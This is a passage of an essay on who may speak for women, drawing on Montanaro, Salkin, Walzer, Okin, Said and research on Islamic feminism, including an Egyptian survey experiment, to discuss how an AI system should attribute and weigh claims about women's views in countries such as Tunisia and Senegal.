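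Montanaro distinguishes the people a spokesperson claims to represent (the claimed constituency) from those who can approve or stop the spokesperson's work (the authorizing constituency). Bono's claimed constituency is poor and sick Africans, while his authorizing constituency is the roughly seven million members of his organisation, ONE. When the two groups barely overlap, Montanaro sees reason to suspect paternalism and a risk that the spokesperson's loyalties will shift towards funders. The National Organization for Women, an American association, has a milder version of the problem. Its members authorize it, but it seeks equality for all women, and Montanaro asks on what grounds it represents women who aren't members.

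Montanaro also judges an organisation by its effects. Despite the mismatch, a group that wins something valuable for people who never authorized it has still done them good, though not in a recognisably democratic way. Some people cannot authorize anyone. *The democratic legitimacy of 'self-appointed' representatives* bases the democratic case for such representatives on the principle that people whom a decision may affect should have some say in it. At 16, Maimouna was too young to vote or to be included in Afrobarometer's samples of adults. A national majority on abortion after rape leaves out many of the girls whom the law affects most, and an association that takes up their cases may be the closest thing they have to a representative.

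### What the listener contributes

In *Speaking for Others* (2024), the philosopher Wendy Salkin argues that an audience makes someone an informal representative by treating them as one. This can happen to people who never sought the role. If a woman complains at a council meeting about her own street, the councillors may treat her complaint as the whole neighbourhood's. Salkin lists four ways audiences do this: attributing one person's words to the whole group, treating the person as a credible source on the group, relying on their account of what the group wants, and inviting them to stand in for it.

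AI systems do the first three of these all the time. A system that reads an association's press release and writes "Senegalese women demand" attributes the association's words to every woman in the country. If it gives the same answer to thousands of users, it confers the role thousands of times, and the women are unlikely to hear of it.

People can also become representatives against their will, which Salkin calls conscription. Townsend and Lupin (2021), in *Representation and Epistemic Violence*, observe that members of subordinated groups find the role especially hard to escape, even when they disavow it. Souad Gharsalli told a reporter how she lost her share of her family's land near Kasserine. She did not offer to speak for Tunisian women, so an AI that quotes her as their voice is conscripting her.

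Salkin argues that listeners may treat someone as a group's spokesperson only if it is reasonable to think the person knows enough, the person is willing, the group has authorized the person or would do so, and no standing objection remains unanswered. Salkin admits these conditions are difficult to meet. Taken literally, they would rule out most sentences that begin "Women in Tunisia want". An AI can avoid most of the difficulty by attributing a statement to the organisation that made it, since it then treats nobody as a spokesperson for all women.

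Authorization matters most when a spokesperson concedes something on other people's behalf. In 1895 the educator Booker T. Washington told a mixed audience in Atlanta that the wisest Black Americans regarded agitation for social equality as folly. White politicians treated this as a concession by Black Americans in general, who had not authorized Washington to make one. On Salkin's account, he was their informal representative because influential audiences treated him as one, but he had no power to concede anything for them. Similarly, if a women's association accepts a compromise on inheritance, an AI should report that the association has accepted it, not that the country's women have.

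In Salkin's view, those who speak for an oppressed group must consult its members, be open with them, welcome criticism, tolerate dissent, and use their influence against the injustice the group suffers. These duties can conflict, since a campaign that stops to consult everyone may miss its chance in parliament. Salkin also warns that the better-off members of a group may set its agenda. The founders of the Southern Christian Leadership Conference, King's organisation, concentrated on the vote and on dignified treatment in public places, and the poorest Black southerners went largely unheard, though no one had lied about them. The historian Barbara Ransby, whom Salkin quotes, pointed out that many sharecroppers could barely pay the bus fare even after desegregation.

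Speaking for others can do harm, so the philosopher Linda Alcoff (1994), in *The Problem of Speaking for Others*, takes seriously the proposal that women should speak only for themselves. Anne Cameron, a white Canadian novelist, wrote in the first person as a Native woman. In 1988 a group of Native women writers asked her to "move over", and she agreed. They were concerned that readers would listen to her instead of them, and did not fault her intentions.

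Alcoff nevertheless rejects silence as a general rule. If people may speak only for their own group, someone has to decide how narrowly to define it, and a white woman's right to speak for all women is already doubtful. If they may speak only for themselves, people with influence can abandon those without it. MIT's *Privilege and Speaking for Others* (2014), a set of lecture notes on Alcoff's essay, lists the questions she wants speakers to ask instead: why they want to speak, how their position affects what they say, whom they are accountable to, and what effects their words are likely to have.

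Alcoff also argues that speaking about people overlaps with speaking for them, since both involve describing who they are and what they need. On this view, an AI that only "describes" Tunisian women is also helping to represent them. That seems right as a warning, but speaking about people is still easier to check than speaking for them. A reader can check "57% of women in a 2017 poll opposed equal inheritance" against the poll, but not "Tunisian women want their traditions respected," which presents one interpretation of the poll as the women's own message.

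### What debate can find that a questionnaire can't

A survey adds up answers that women give separately, usually to a stranger, without discussing them with each other. In *When Protest Makes Policy*, the political scientist S. Laurel Weldon argues that this is a poor way to discover what a disadvantaged group has in common. Weldon studied movements of women, women of colour and workers in the United States and other rich countries. She concluded that such movements can do as much to articulate a group's perspective as political parties or legislators from the group, and sometimes more. In Weldon's view, women develop this perspective together. Each knows her own circumstances, but she learns which of her troubles are part of a wider pattern only by talking and arguing with others.

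A women's movement can name a problem that many women share but have no word for, as happened with "sexual harassment". In 1975 Carmita Wood, who had left her job at Cornell University because of a professor's advances, could not get unemployment benefit because she had no accepted reason for leaving. Women who met to support her found that most of them had similar stories, and they chose the term "sexual harassment" to describe what had happened to them. A pollster in 1970 could not have used that term, and a woman who thought she had just been unlucky in her boss would have had little to report. Once the movement had named the problem, pollsters could count how many women had experienced it.

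Unlike a survey, debate within a movement includes only the women who turn up, and those who disagree tend to leave, so the movement can become united around views that are less typical of women. (The class and funding of activists raise a related worry, which belongs with the Westernization charge.) Conservative women's organisations also hold meetings and change their minds, and a counter-movement may debate women's interests just as much before settling on a view. Debate makes a position more considered, but it is weak evidence of how many other women would accept it.

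Weldon's argument therefore seems stronger for identifying problems than for choosing remedies. If a user asks what difficulties Tunisian women face over land, the women's associations may know of practices that no questionnaire covers, such as the one that deprived Gharsalli of her land. The poll is the better source on whether Tunisian women favour equal shares as the remedy.

### Influence and shared priorities

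In *The Civic Origins of Progressive Policy Change* (2012), Mala Htun and Weldon compared government policy on violence against women in 70 countries in 1975, 1985, 1995 and 2005. They scored each government from 0 to 10 for measures such as shelters, rape crisis centres, legal reform, training for police and other professionals, and public education. Countries with strong and autonomous feminist movements, meaning movements that parties and other organisations did not control, had adopted more of these measures. The strength of the movement explained the differences between countries better than national wealth, left-wing parties or the number of women in parliament.

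This is good evidence that movements matter and that they raised a problem parties and legislatures had been slow to address, but it is weak evidence that they represent women. Htun and Weldon measured what governments did and how strong the movements were, but not how many women agreed with the movements. A movement supported by one woman in five could therefore receive the same strength rating as one supported by four in five. Small, well-organised groups, such as farm lobbies, often get their way in politics. The study bears more on Montanaro's question about effects, because a woman who finds a bed in a shelter has gained from the movement whether or not she ever approved of it.

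Researchers can check representativeness more directly by comparing leaders' priorities with those of ordinary women. *In Whose Interest?* (2019), by Amanda Clayton and colleagues, does this for 17 countries in sub-Saharan Africa, using surveys of more than 800 members of parliament and about 19,000 citizens. In both groups, women were more likely than men to give priority to poverty, health care and women's rights, while men leaned towards infrastructure such as roads. Members of parliament are usually richer and far better educated than their voters, so the result suggests that women can join an elite without losing touch with what other women want.

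Evidence about legislators does not show that activists share women's priorities. Legislators have to win elections, or at least keep the favour of a party that does, while the leaders of a women's association do not. Women legislators can also differ widely from women citizens even if women in both groups care more about a subject than men do. In an invented example, 3% of women citizens and 1% of men citizens name women's rights as a priority, compared with 20% of women legislators and 5% of men legislators. Women name the subject more often than men in both groups, but women legislators name it nearly seven times as often as women citizens. People who share a priority may also want opposite things done about it. A Senegalese woman, for example, can rank women's health first and think that abortion after rape is wrong.

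An AI should assess separately whether a movement shares women's priorities and whether it shares their positions. A movement may hold a view that most women share on a subject few of them care much about, such as land inheritance when their families own no land. It may also work on what women care about most but propose a solution they reject.

### Do movements foresee later majorities?

Defenders of movements also point out that campaigners for women's rights have often begun as a minority and ended with nearly everyone on their side, so perhaps an AI should treat such campaigners as representative before most people agree with them. They often cite Switzerland, where 67% of the men voting rejected women's suffrage in federal elections in February 1959 and 66% approved it in February 1971. The suffrage associations had correctly anticipated the change, and anyone who took the 1959 result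 as a lasting statement of Swiss values would have been wrong within 12 years.

Swiss women also organised against their own enfranchisement. The League of Swiss Women against Women's Suffrage held that politics was men's business and that women served the country better in the home and in the community. An observer in 1959 could have cited its members as a reason to doubt that the suffragists spoke for Swiss women. Only men could vote in that year's referendum, so its result is not direct evidence of women's opinions. But two cantons had already held consultative ballots of women, and more than 80% of those who took part in Geneva in 1952, and more than 70% in Basel in 1954, wanted the vote. Both places were urban, and women who disliked the idea of voting may well have stayed away, so the national figure was probably lower. Still, most Swiss women may have agreed with the suffragists all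 along. If so, the case is a poor model for Tunisia, where most of the women polled opposed the reform.

American women's campaign against alcohol began in much the same way but ended differently. The Woman's Christian Temperance Union, founded in 1874, became the largest women's organisation in the United States. Its members had good reason to think drink was a women's issue, since a drunken husband could beat his wife and spend the family's money, and she had few ways to leave him. Under Frances Willard, the union also campaigned for women's suffrage, partly so that women could vote against saloons. After decades of effort by the union and its allies, Prohibition became part of the Constitution and took effect in January 1920. An observer that year might have concluded that the temperance women, like the suffragists, had held a view that the rest of the country later came to share.

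Other women helped bring about the repeal of Prohibition in 1933. Pauline Sabin, a prominent Republican who had once supported Prohibition, founded the Women's Organization for National Prohibition Reform in 1929. Within a few years it claimed more than a million members, several times as many as the temperance union. Sabin reportedly decided to oppose Prohibition after hearing Ella Boole, the union's president, tell a congressional committee, "I represent the women of America!" Sabin thought that Boole did not represent her. Her reaction is a clear example of what Saward calls reading back.

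The repeal of Prohibition shows that a movement can have deep roots, a serious grievance, a long record of debate and a historic victory, and still lose the majority it won. An observer in 1920 could not have told from the movement's sincerity or organisation which of its two great causes, the vote or Prohibition, would last. Repeal doesn't show that the temperance women were wrong about drunken husbands, or that they never spoke for many women.

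People tend to overestimate how often movements win over a majority because they remember the winners better than the losers. Schoolbooks honour campaigns whose demands everyone now accepts, while most failed campaigns have left little more than boxes of pamphlets. Suppose that out of 100 movements that began against a majority, 10 won it over for good and 90 did not. If historians still write about 9 of the 10 winners but only 9 of the 90 losers, then half of the 18 movements readers know of were ahead of their time, though the true share is one in ten. These numbers are made up, but the record will overstate the success rate whenever people remember winners better than losers. A language model learns from what people have written, so it is likely to pick up the same distortion.

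Even when a majority comes to agree with a movement, the movement may not have predicted the change. It may have changed people's minds, or a new law may have made the idea familiar, and in either case the movement helped produce the later opinion. An AI that tells a user Tunisian women will come to support equal inheritance is making a forecast, and it needs evidence such as a steady trend among younger women. The Tunisian figures on male authority fell and then rose again, which is a reason to be careful.

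### Checking a claim issue by issue

A women's movement may be able to speak for women on one issue but not on another. On Salkin's account, an audience gives a representative that role in a particular context, and the role does not carry over to other contexts. A Tunisian association that runs shelters may have earned the right to speak about what battered wives need, but not about inheritance. Before an AI writes that an organisation speaks for women on an issue, it should look for evidence that the organisation represents them on that issue.

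Membership is usually the easiest thing to find out. The AI should ask how many members an organisation has, where they live, whether they joined over this issue, and whether they include women the law affects. A large membership supports a claim to speak for women but doesn't prove it, because organisations tend to overstate their numbers and Sabin's million members were also a minority of American women. A small membership is a weaker objection where joining is dangerous or shameful. Salkin accepts that outsiders may be better spokespeople when speaking up would expose a group's own members to serious harm, as it would for a girl whose father raped her.

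Accountability concerns what happens when leaders make mistakes. In some organisations, the members elect the leadership, see the accounts and can force a change of policy. In others, only a board and a few donors can do so. The AI can use Montanaro's comparison between the people an organisation claims to speak for and the people who could stop it. If the two groups are very different, the organisation may still have useful expertise, and the AI can cite it as an expert, as it would a hospital or a law faculty.

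It is harder to establish whether the women affected can object, and whether anyone would hear them if they did. Silence from village women may mean that they agree, that they have never heard of the campaign, or that they have no way to reply. Evidence of consultation helps, such as public meetings in local languages, or demands that changed after women complained. De Wilde, Vik and colleagues report in *How unelected representatives are reshaping democracy* that activists can make citizens feel represented, especially marginalised groups, so pollsters could also ask women about this directly. "Does this association speak for women like you?" would often be more useful than another question about abortion, because a woman may disagree with an association about abortion and still trust it to defend her, or agree with it and resent its manner.

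Finally, the AI should check for rival organisations. If several women's organisations take opposite positions, as those that claim to speak for Indian Muslim women do, the AI should not treat any one of them as the sole representative. It should name the main ones, including the conservative ones, and apply the same checks to each. Any organisation that men finance and direct, whether feminist or part of a counter-movement, has a weaker claim to speak for women than one that women run. If the rivals have about equal grassroots support, the AI can say that women have organised on both sides and give the survey figures for women. If only one organisation exists, the AI should find out whether the government allows others before treating the lack of a rival as consent.

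## Weighing the internal critic's argument

A women's association may have few members, answer only to its donors and face a large majority against it, and still be right. The checks on its claim to speak for women help determine whether it represents them, but whether it is right depends on its reasons. Walzer remarks in *Social Criticism and Social Theory* that an argument with no prospect of success can still be morally necessary. Suppose Senegal's women jurists argue that a state that has promised to protect girls may not force a 16-year-old to bear her father's child. An opponent can deny that the state made such a promise, deny that it covers this case, or say that a duty to the unborn child outweighs it, but citing a survey majority against such abortions makes none of these objections.

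The same would be true if a foreigner made the argument. But an internal critic, a member of the society who objects to its prevailing norms, has some advantages. She lives under the rules, has heard her neighbours defend them, and will have to live with the result if she wins. Walzer built a theory of social criticism around people like her.

### Amos and Jonah

Walzer (1985), in *Interpretation and Social Criticism*, describes three ways of arriving at moral principles. Some people claim to discover them in revelation or natural law. Others invent them, as John Rawls did when he asked what rules people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. Walzer prefers the third way, interpreting the morality people already live by. He compares invented principles to a hotel room. Travellers from different countries could probably agree on a decent one, but would have no reason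 to live in it once they got home. He likens ordinary moral argument to the work of a judge making sense of conflicting precedents.

Walzer's model is the connected critic, who argues with fellow members of a society from values they already profess. He contrasts the connected critic with an imperial judge who applies "advanced" principles to a backward colony, and who may be a native with a degree from Paris or Oxford. A connected critic can also have studied abroad, but tries to tie new ideas to the local culture. Walzer says that critical distance "is measured in inches", and that the critic needs independence from the people in power but not from the society as a whole.

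His main example is the prophet Amos, who attacked the rich of ancient Israel in the eighth century BC. Archaeologists have found that luxurious homes and hovels had by then replaced the fairly uniform houses of earlier centuries. Amos accused the rich of lying down beside the altars on clothes taken as pledges from poor debtors. Amos's listeners knew the law that required a creditor to return a pledged cloak by sunset because the debtor had nothing else to sleep in. He also mocked merchants who kept the Sabbath but were impatient for it to end so they could resume cheating. The people he accused professed the religion he was appealing to, so they could not dismiss his standard as foreign.

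Jonah, by contrast, went to the foreign city of Nineveh with a one-sentence message that it would fall in forty days. He knew nothing of its laws or history, so he could appeal only to what Walzer calls a minimal code, the prohibitions that nearly every society accepts, such as those on murder and gross cruelty. In Walzer's view, an outsider can properly condemn such violence but has little to say about how a society should arrange its common life. An AI system is in Jonah's position in almost every society. It can report what a local critic like Amos argues, but it should attribute the argument and not write as if it were a member of that society.

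The comparison doesn't prove that connected critics are more persuasive. In the Bible, the people of Nineveh repent, while Israel's own prophets report no similar success. Walzer mentions this irony but doesn't discuss it further.

### Why a ruling culture gives its critics material

A critic can argue from shared values only if the society professes some that count against its own practices. Walzer thinks almost every society does, drawing on Karl Marx and the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci. Rulers who openly said they governed for their own benefit would persuade nobody, so they claim to serve everyone. To make the claim believable, they have to include in the values they profess something the people below them want. The French revolutionaries who proclaimed equality meant mainly equality before the law and careers open to talent. But the word can mean more than that, and socialists later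 used it to condemn the society that had adopted it as a slogan.

A defender of Tunisia's inheritance law makes a similar concession by saying that Islam honours women and treats them justly. A reformer can accept that claim and ask whether Souad Gharsalli's brother treated her justly when he had her sign away her land. The reformer's picture of the tradition doesn't have to be historically accurate, either. Walzer suspects that the stories Russian radicals told about the old village commune were largely fanciful, but he says that many Russians held the values in those stories.

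In Walzer's account, the internal critic may lose the argument. The priest who opposed Amos could have cited other texts, and most people may reject the critic's new interpretation. Marxists said that workers who were satisfied with the equality they had were suffering from false consciousness. Walzer replies that workers can be wrong about facts, such as how unequal incomes are, but he doubts that they can be wrong about what equality means in their own lives. By the same reasoning, a reformer can correct a Tunisian woman who misunderstands the inheritance law, but if she understands it and still thinks it fair, the reformer has to persuade her.

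He also retells a story from the Talmud in which Rabbi Eliezer disagrees with all the other sages on a point of law. A stream flows backwards to support him, and then a voice from heaven declares him right. Rabbi Joshua answers that the law "is not in heaven", and the majority prevails. Walzer thinks Joshua was right about the procedure, but points out that the story leaves open who was right about the law. He draws the same distinction about votes in an assembly.

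### Okin's objection and Walzer's concession

Susan Moller Okin wrote her doctoral dissertation under Walzer and became one of his most important critics. She challenged his *Spheres of Justice* (1983), which holds that a society should distribute each good, such as education or political office, according to what that good means to its members. *Justice & Gender*, an article by Okin, calls Walzer a "partial exception" among theorists who had ignored gender. But she thought his theory could not help women, because the shared meanings it relied on ranked women below men. If everyone sees science as men's work, a university that allocates places on that basis will exclude women.

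Walzer's essay *Feminism and Me*, published in Dissent, recounts his argument with Okin. He first replied that an understanding of education that excludes women is not shared, since women presumably don't share it. It belongs to the dominant group, and a critic can find material for a different understanding in what the excluded women think. Okin answered that he had missed how complete male dominance could be. Men had shaped religious texts, politics, popular stories and common sense, and women accepted the result because they had few other ideas to draw on. In her view, only universal principles, starting from the equality of the sexes, could provide a basis for criticising all of it.

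Okin also asked what would follow if women did come to disagree. She answered that there would be "two irreconcilable accounts of what is just", and she saw no way to choose between them without a universal standard. Walzer replies with the argument from Gramsci. Because a ruling culture has to claim universality, it contains a local version of the universal principle that dissenters can appeal to. He admits that *Spheres of Justice* lacked this argument and that he saw the need for it only when he read Okin.

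He also concedes that he had missed the "tough realism" of her account of women who feel trapped in a culture where men have already interpreted every fine phrase about equality to exclude them. He accepts that women's oppression is unlike that of a conquered people or a ghetto, because women live with their oppressors, who are also their fathers, husbands and sons. He would have written the book differently if he had understood this. But he does not agree that liberation can come only from outside. He says that a woman who describes herself as trapped is already thinking critically, and that strong feminists are now working to change Islamic, Jewish, Christian and Hindu orthodoxy from within.

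These feminists are good evidence that large religious traditions contain ideas critics can use. They are weaker evidence about every village and household, because a woman who has no access to the texts and no one to talk to is unlikely to publish anything Walzer could read. Walzer allows that small, embattled communities such as the Amish may offer a critic few resources, and that such a critic may have to appeal to a wider tradition. So an AI that finds no internal critics in a community should not conclude that the women there are content.

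### Said on criticism and loyalty

Edward Said, the Palestinian American literary scholar, thought critics' connection to their own side made them too easy on it. His dispute with Walzer began with Walzer's *Exodus and Revolution* (1985), which presents the biblical escape from Egypt as a model for later liberation movements. Said called his review "A Canaanite Reading", after the people the Israelites were commanded to drive out or kill when they reached the promised land. New Lines Magazine's *The Long Shadow of the Debate Between Edward Said and Michael Walzer* points out that Walzer gave the Canaanites four pages out of 200. Said read the book as a defence of Israel's treatment of the Palestinians. According to Hart's *Edward Said and the Religious Effects of Culture*, Walzer called this reading "perverse attribution" and said Said knew that he opposed excluding anyone from moral concern.

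Said's general point does not depend on who was right about the book. He asked whether a critic can be intimate with a people and still keep a critical distance from it, and whether someone who risks isolation deserves more respect than a "loyal member of the complicit majority". Walzer's hero Albert Camus, for example, criticised the violence of the Algerian independence movement while sympathising with the French settlers he had grown up among. The Victorian Web quotes Said as saying that "solidarity before criticism means the end of criticism".

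Walzer has a similar complaint about critics who change sides. He says that Jean-Paul Sartre, who broke with his class and country over Algeria, then seemed unable to criticize the independence movement. Walzer also partly agrees with Said about risk, since his later work puts courage first among the virtues a critic needs. Both men distrust a critic who never finds fault with the side he has joined, and an AI can look for this in the record. An association that condemns violence by its political opponents but stays silent when its allies commit it gives readers a reason to discount what it says about violence.

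Said's objection also raises the question of who is left out of the "we" to whom a critic appeals. A campaign in a Gulf state that argues from the honour a family owes its daughters may do nothing for the Filipino maid in the same house. Balfour (1999), in *The Appeal of Innocence*, finds a related problem in Walzer's own country. Walzer credits the 1863 riots against the American draft law, which let rich men buy their way out of the Civil War, with establishing a principle of equal treatment. He leaves out that the rioters in New York attacked Black residents and burned down a Black orphanage. A critic who tells people that their true values are egalitarian may be giving them too favourable a picture of their history.

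One problem is that "connection" can mean knowing a society from the inside, feeling loyal to it, or sharing its values, and a person may have one of these without the others. A woman who grew up in a devout family in Kasserine and has since lost her faith knows how her relatives defend the inheritance rules and can point out where they contradict themselves. She doesn't need loyalty to do this, and although loyalty may make people more willing to listen to her, it doesn't improve her argument. Walzer tends to treat knowledge and loyalty as one thing, which makes critics like her seem less qualified than they are.

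The political theorist Brooke Ackerly offers a better account of such people in *Political Theory and Feminist Social Criticism* (2000), which draws on the practice of women's activists in the Third World. Ackerly thinks that criticism needs insiders, outsiders and "multi-sited" critics who move between groups. An insider knows the details, but may be used to an injustice or have reason to fear reprisals. An outsider can ask about what insiders take for granted, but is more likely to misunderstand the answers. A multi-sited critic can carry questions from one group to another. In Ackerly's method, critics examine existing practices sceptically, use a revisable list of what people should be able to do and be, and promote discussion that includes women who usually stay silent. No single critic has to do all of this, so an AI need not look for one woman whose view would settle the question.

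### Does a culture have one view?

People who dismiss an internal critic often assume that her culture has a single view and that she has departed from it. The economist Amartya Sen criticised this assumption in his 1997 lecture "Human Rights and Asian Values". Politicians such as Lee Kuan Yew, the former prime minister of Singapore, had argued that Asians value order and discipline above liberty. Sen replied that Asia, with about 60% of the world's people, has no single set of values. The Indian emperor Ashoka called for religious tolerance in the third century BC, and the Mughal emperor Akbar did so in the 1590s, when the Inquisition was still burning heretics in Europe. Even Confucius, whom Lee's supporters liked to cite, told a disciple to serve a prince by telling him the truth, even if it gave offence.

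Sen cited authoritarian Indian writers as well as defenders of tolerance such as Ashoka, and he did not claim that Asian traditions were liberal. He also noted that Aristotle, a hero of the Western tradition, left women and slaves out of his ideas about freedom. Sen's examples show that a defence of tolerance can be authentically Indian, but not how many Indians agreed with Ashoka. An AI that quotes an old text to prove what most people think now is using the wrong evidence for a descriptive question.

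The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams goes further in *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (1997), arguing that people within a culture disagree about what its rules mean, and that cultures are not sealed, harmonious wholes. She rejects the excuse some philosophers have made for the slaveholders of ancient Greece, that their culture made them unable to see that slavery was wrong. She thinks they were unwilling to see it. Aristotle mentions people who held that slavery was contrary to nature, so the criticism was available to anyone who cared to consider it. Moody-Adams calls the refusal to find out what one could and should know "affected ignorance".

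Religious doctrine can be divided in the same way. Rahman observes in *Islamic doctrine and women’s economic rights* that Islam contains some rules that favour women's economic rights and others that count against them. Her study of Muslim-majority states from 1990 to 2014 found that Islam was not a major influence on how far those states protected these rights, while other cultural and economic factors were strong predictors. An AI that explains a country's inheritance or employment law by saying "Islam requires it" leaves out the people who chose which rules to apply.

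### Arguing from the Qur'an

Islamic feminism is probably the clearest current example of Walzer's method, although the name is contested. Hesová (2019), in *Secular, Islamic or Muslim feminism?*, reports that many Muslim feminists refuse to use the name and that some of the women involved reject feminism outright. An AI should use whatever name a woman gives herself. These women all argue for equality from Islamic sources, though in different ways.

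The Moroccan sociologist Fatima Mernissi once asked her grocer whether a woman could lead Muslims. He was horrified, and another customer quoted one of the best-known sayings of the Prophet, that a people who entrust their affairs to a woman will never prosper. In *The Veil and the Male Elite*, first published in French in 1987, Mernissi traced the saying to a companion of the Prophet named Abu Bakra. He recalled it about 25 years after he said he had heard it, when the Prophet's widow Aisha had just lost a battle and he had reason to please the winners. An earlier caliph had also had him flogged for false testimony. Mernissi argued that he was not a reliable witness by the strict standards that early Muslim scholars themselves set.

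Amina Wadud, an American scholar of Islam, reinterprets the Qur'an. In the preface to *Quran and Women* (2014), she reasons that if Muslims' conduct determines what Islam means, women and men are not equal in it. But she holds that only an explicit statement in the Qur'an could oblige a believer to accept that inequality, and her research convinced her that the text treats women as full human beings. Surveys measure what Muslims think and do, so Wadud would not regard a survey majority as evidence about Islam at all. One verse calls men the protectors and maintainers of women, but Wadud reads it as conditional on men actually supporting women. On her reading, the verse describes a duty and does not declare men superior.

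Interpretation doesn't always give Wadud the conclusion she wants. The same verse contains a clause that most translators take as permission for a husband to strike his wife. Wadud wrote in 2006 that she had tried for years to find an acceptable reading and had decided to say no to the literal text. Her defenders say she was following the Qur'an's own principle of justice, while her opponents say she was judging scripture by an outside standard. Both descriptions seem partly right, and Okin would probably have said that Wadud had been relying on a universal principle all along.

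Musawah, whose name means "equality" in Arabic, is a movement to reform Muslim family law that began in Kuala Lumpur in 2009. It distinguishes sharia, which believers regard as God's way, from fiqh, the rules that human jurists have drawn from it. Musawah argues that because jurists worked in particular times and places, other people may revise their conclusions. The movement also relies on international human rights, national constitutions and research into how families live, which makes it a good example of what Ackerly means by multi-sited criticism.

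Some activists choose their arguments to suit the audience. Asifa, one of the Muslim women in interviews that Informed Comment (2017) describes, uses religious arguments about women's education when her listeners may have religious objections, but not when she speaks to a secular feminist audience. This is honest if she believes both the religious and the secular arguments. Still, an AI that quotes only her religious arguments would give an incomplete account of her reasons.

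This combination of religion and feminism is fairly widespread. *Support for feminism among highly religious Muslim citizens in the Arab region* (Glas and Spierings, 2019) analysed survey answers from 64,000 Muslims in the Middle East and North Africa. About one in five combined a strong attachment to Islam with support for feminism, which is a minority but far too many people to dismiss as a few professors. This group was about as feminist as the secular feminists in the sample.

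### The Egyptian experiment

Political scientists Tarek Masoud, Amaney Jamal and Elizabeth Nugent tested whether a Qur'anic argument for women's leadership changes what people say. *Between Dictates and Dispensations* (Jamal, Masoud and Nugent, 2014) describes the design. In November 2013, interviewers questioned 2,597 adults face to face in 22 of Egypt's 27 governorates, and the analysis covered the 2,494 who were not Christian. Respondents chose which opinion was closer to their own, that it is not good for a woman to be president or prime minister or that there is no problem with it, and could also answer "don't know".

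The researchers randomly assigned respondents to five groups of about 500. One group heard only the question. The other four groups first heard a short argument that began with "some people say" or similar words. The Qur'anic argument for women leaders cited a verse in which believing men and women are protectors of one another, along with the claim that God does not distinguish between their capabilities. The Qur'anic argument against them cited the verse about men as the protectors of women that Wadud reinterprets. Both scientific arguments cited a 2010 study by "leading scholars", which was said to have found women equal to men as leaders in one version and inferior in the other.

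Jamal and colleagues report the results as logistic regression coefficients. Coefficients that total *x* correspond to a share of 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)). The total for the group that heard no argument is −0.726, which means 32.6% favoured women leaders. The Qur'anic argument for women leaders adds 0.341, which raises the share to 40.5%. The other coefficients convert in the same way.

| Argument heard before the question | Share who saw no problem with a woman leader |
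|---|---|
| None | 32.6% |
| Qur'anic, in favour | 40.5% |
| Scientific, in favour | 34.3% |
| Qur'anic, against | 36.2% |
| Scientific, against | 34.9% |

Only the Qur'anic argument in favour made a statistically significant difference from hearing no argument. Harvard Kennedy School's *Using the Qur'an to Empower Arab Women?* summarises the effect as a 24% increase over no argument and 18% over the scientific argument. These are relative increases. The gains are about 8 and 6 percentage points, so an AI that reports only "24%" may lead users to imagine a much larger change. With groups of this size, the 95% margin of error on each gain is about 6 points, so the gain over no argument was probably between 2 and 14 points, and the advantage over the scientific argument could be close to zero. Even after hearing the Qur'anic argument, most respondents did not approve of a woman leader.

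The researchers ran a parallel test on whether the government should cap wages, and neither Qur'anic nor scientific arguments changed the answers. They conclude that people who depart from a religious orthodoxy want a religious justification for doing so, which they call the "dispensation effect". The Qur'anic argument against women leaders may have failed because Egyptians had already heard it so often. Its failure also counts against the idea that respondents agreed with whatever verse the interviewer read out.

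The published version, *Using the Qur’ān to Empower Arab Women?* (Masoud, Nugent and Jamal 2016), found that the argument was more likely to persuade people who were less educated or less pious, and men interviewed by women. Most of the less pious still prayed daily. The researchers suggest that very devout people already knew the orthodox interpretation of the verse. These comparisons rest on much smaller groups, and the differences by education were not statistically significant in the 2014 analysis.

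The experiment measured one answer given moments after one argument, so it doesn't show whether any change of mind lasted. Some respondents may have approved of women leaders all along and felt free to say so once they had a verse to cite. It was also an easy test for the Qur'anic argument, which was compared with an appeal to an unnamed study by unnamed scholars. A secular campaigner would be more likely to talk about equal citizenship, the constitution or a competent woman the listener knows, none of which the experiment tested.

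Connection therefore makes an argument intelligible to the people it addresses and may make some of them more willing to accept it, but it doesn't make the argument true. Even if the Qur'anic argument against women leaders had persuaded 8% of Egyptians, that would not have made women worse presidents. Connection also doesn't show that many people hold the critic's view. Finding that out takes surveys such as the one Glas and Spierings used. An AI can tell a user that Wadud's argument starts from premises most Muslims accept, but that most of them may still reject its conclusion.

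### Secular critics and conservative ones

Walzer's theory can easily become unfair to secular critics. If an AI takes "connected" to mean "religious", it will present Musawah as the authentic voice of Muslim women and a secular lawyer in Tunis as a Westernized outsider. *Challenging Binaries to Promote Women's Equality* (Tadros and Khan, 2018) objects to this pairing of "Western" with "secular" and "authentic" with "religious". Walzer's definition doesn't require it either, because a society's professed values include its constitution, the promises of its independence movement and the treaties it has ratified. When Senegalese associations hold their government to the Maputo Protocol, they are making a connected argument without quoting scripture. The philosopher Uma Narayan makes a similar point about women's own experience when she defends local feminists against the charge of Westernization.

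Religious critics may also have had little choice but to argue in religious terms. *From Tehran to Taksim*, a comparison of Iran and Turkey, describes Iranian activists who frame their demands this way because they work within a theocratic system. If a government punishes secular speech, most of its critics will be religious, and an outsider who counts them may conclude that Iranian women want only religious reform. Other people object to the religious method even where women choose it freely. Abdelal, in *Islamic Feminism and the Politics of Gender*, argues that Islamic feminism relies on patriarchal ways of interpreting scripture and so limits what women can ask for. However, OpenGlobalRights' *Partners in prayer* suggests, from a 2012 poll in and around Rabat and Casablanca, that the quarrel between secular and religious camps may be largely confined to elites.

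Walzer has a serious worry about criticism that ignores local values. If people don't understand or accept a critic's principles, a critic who wants results will be tempted to use force or manipulation, as the Bolsheviks did in Russia. Many of the Tunisians who marched against the inheritance report in 2018 feared reform from above for similar reasons. But this worry is about how to carry out a reform, so it gives an AI no reason to leave out a secular argument, or to place it below a religious one, when a user asks whether the law is just.

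Conservatives can be connected critics too. Walzer's examples include Cato, the Roman who thought society had declined since his youth, and Walzer says that looking backward may be the best thing a critic can do in a decadent society. A woman who learns to interpret scripture also doesn't necessarily become a feminist. Oasis' *Woman amongst Sheikhs* describes Aisha Abd al-Rahman, an Egyptian who wrote as Bint al-Shati'. She was the first woman to make her name in Qur'anic studies, and she kept to traditional positions on women.

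Suppose a woman preacher in Tunisia tells husbands that they take a double share of their parents' land but don't give their wives and sisters the support that Islamic law requires. Like Amos, she is criticizing her listeners for violating a value they profess. She would make men perform their duties, whereas a reformer who starts from the same failure would give women equal shares. An AI that calls only the reformer an internal critic has let its own view of inheritance decide who counts as one. It should present both arguments and explain that they differ over whether a woman without land of her own can rely on a man's duty to support her. Gharsalli's experience with her brother and the testimony that Human Rights Watch collected from survivors of domestic violence are both evidence on that question.

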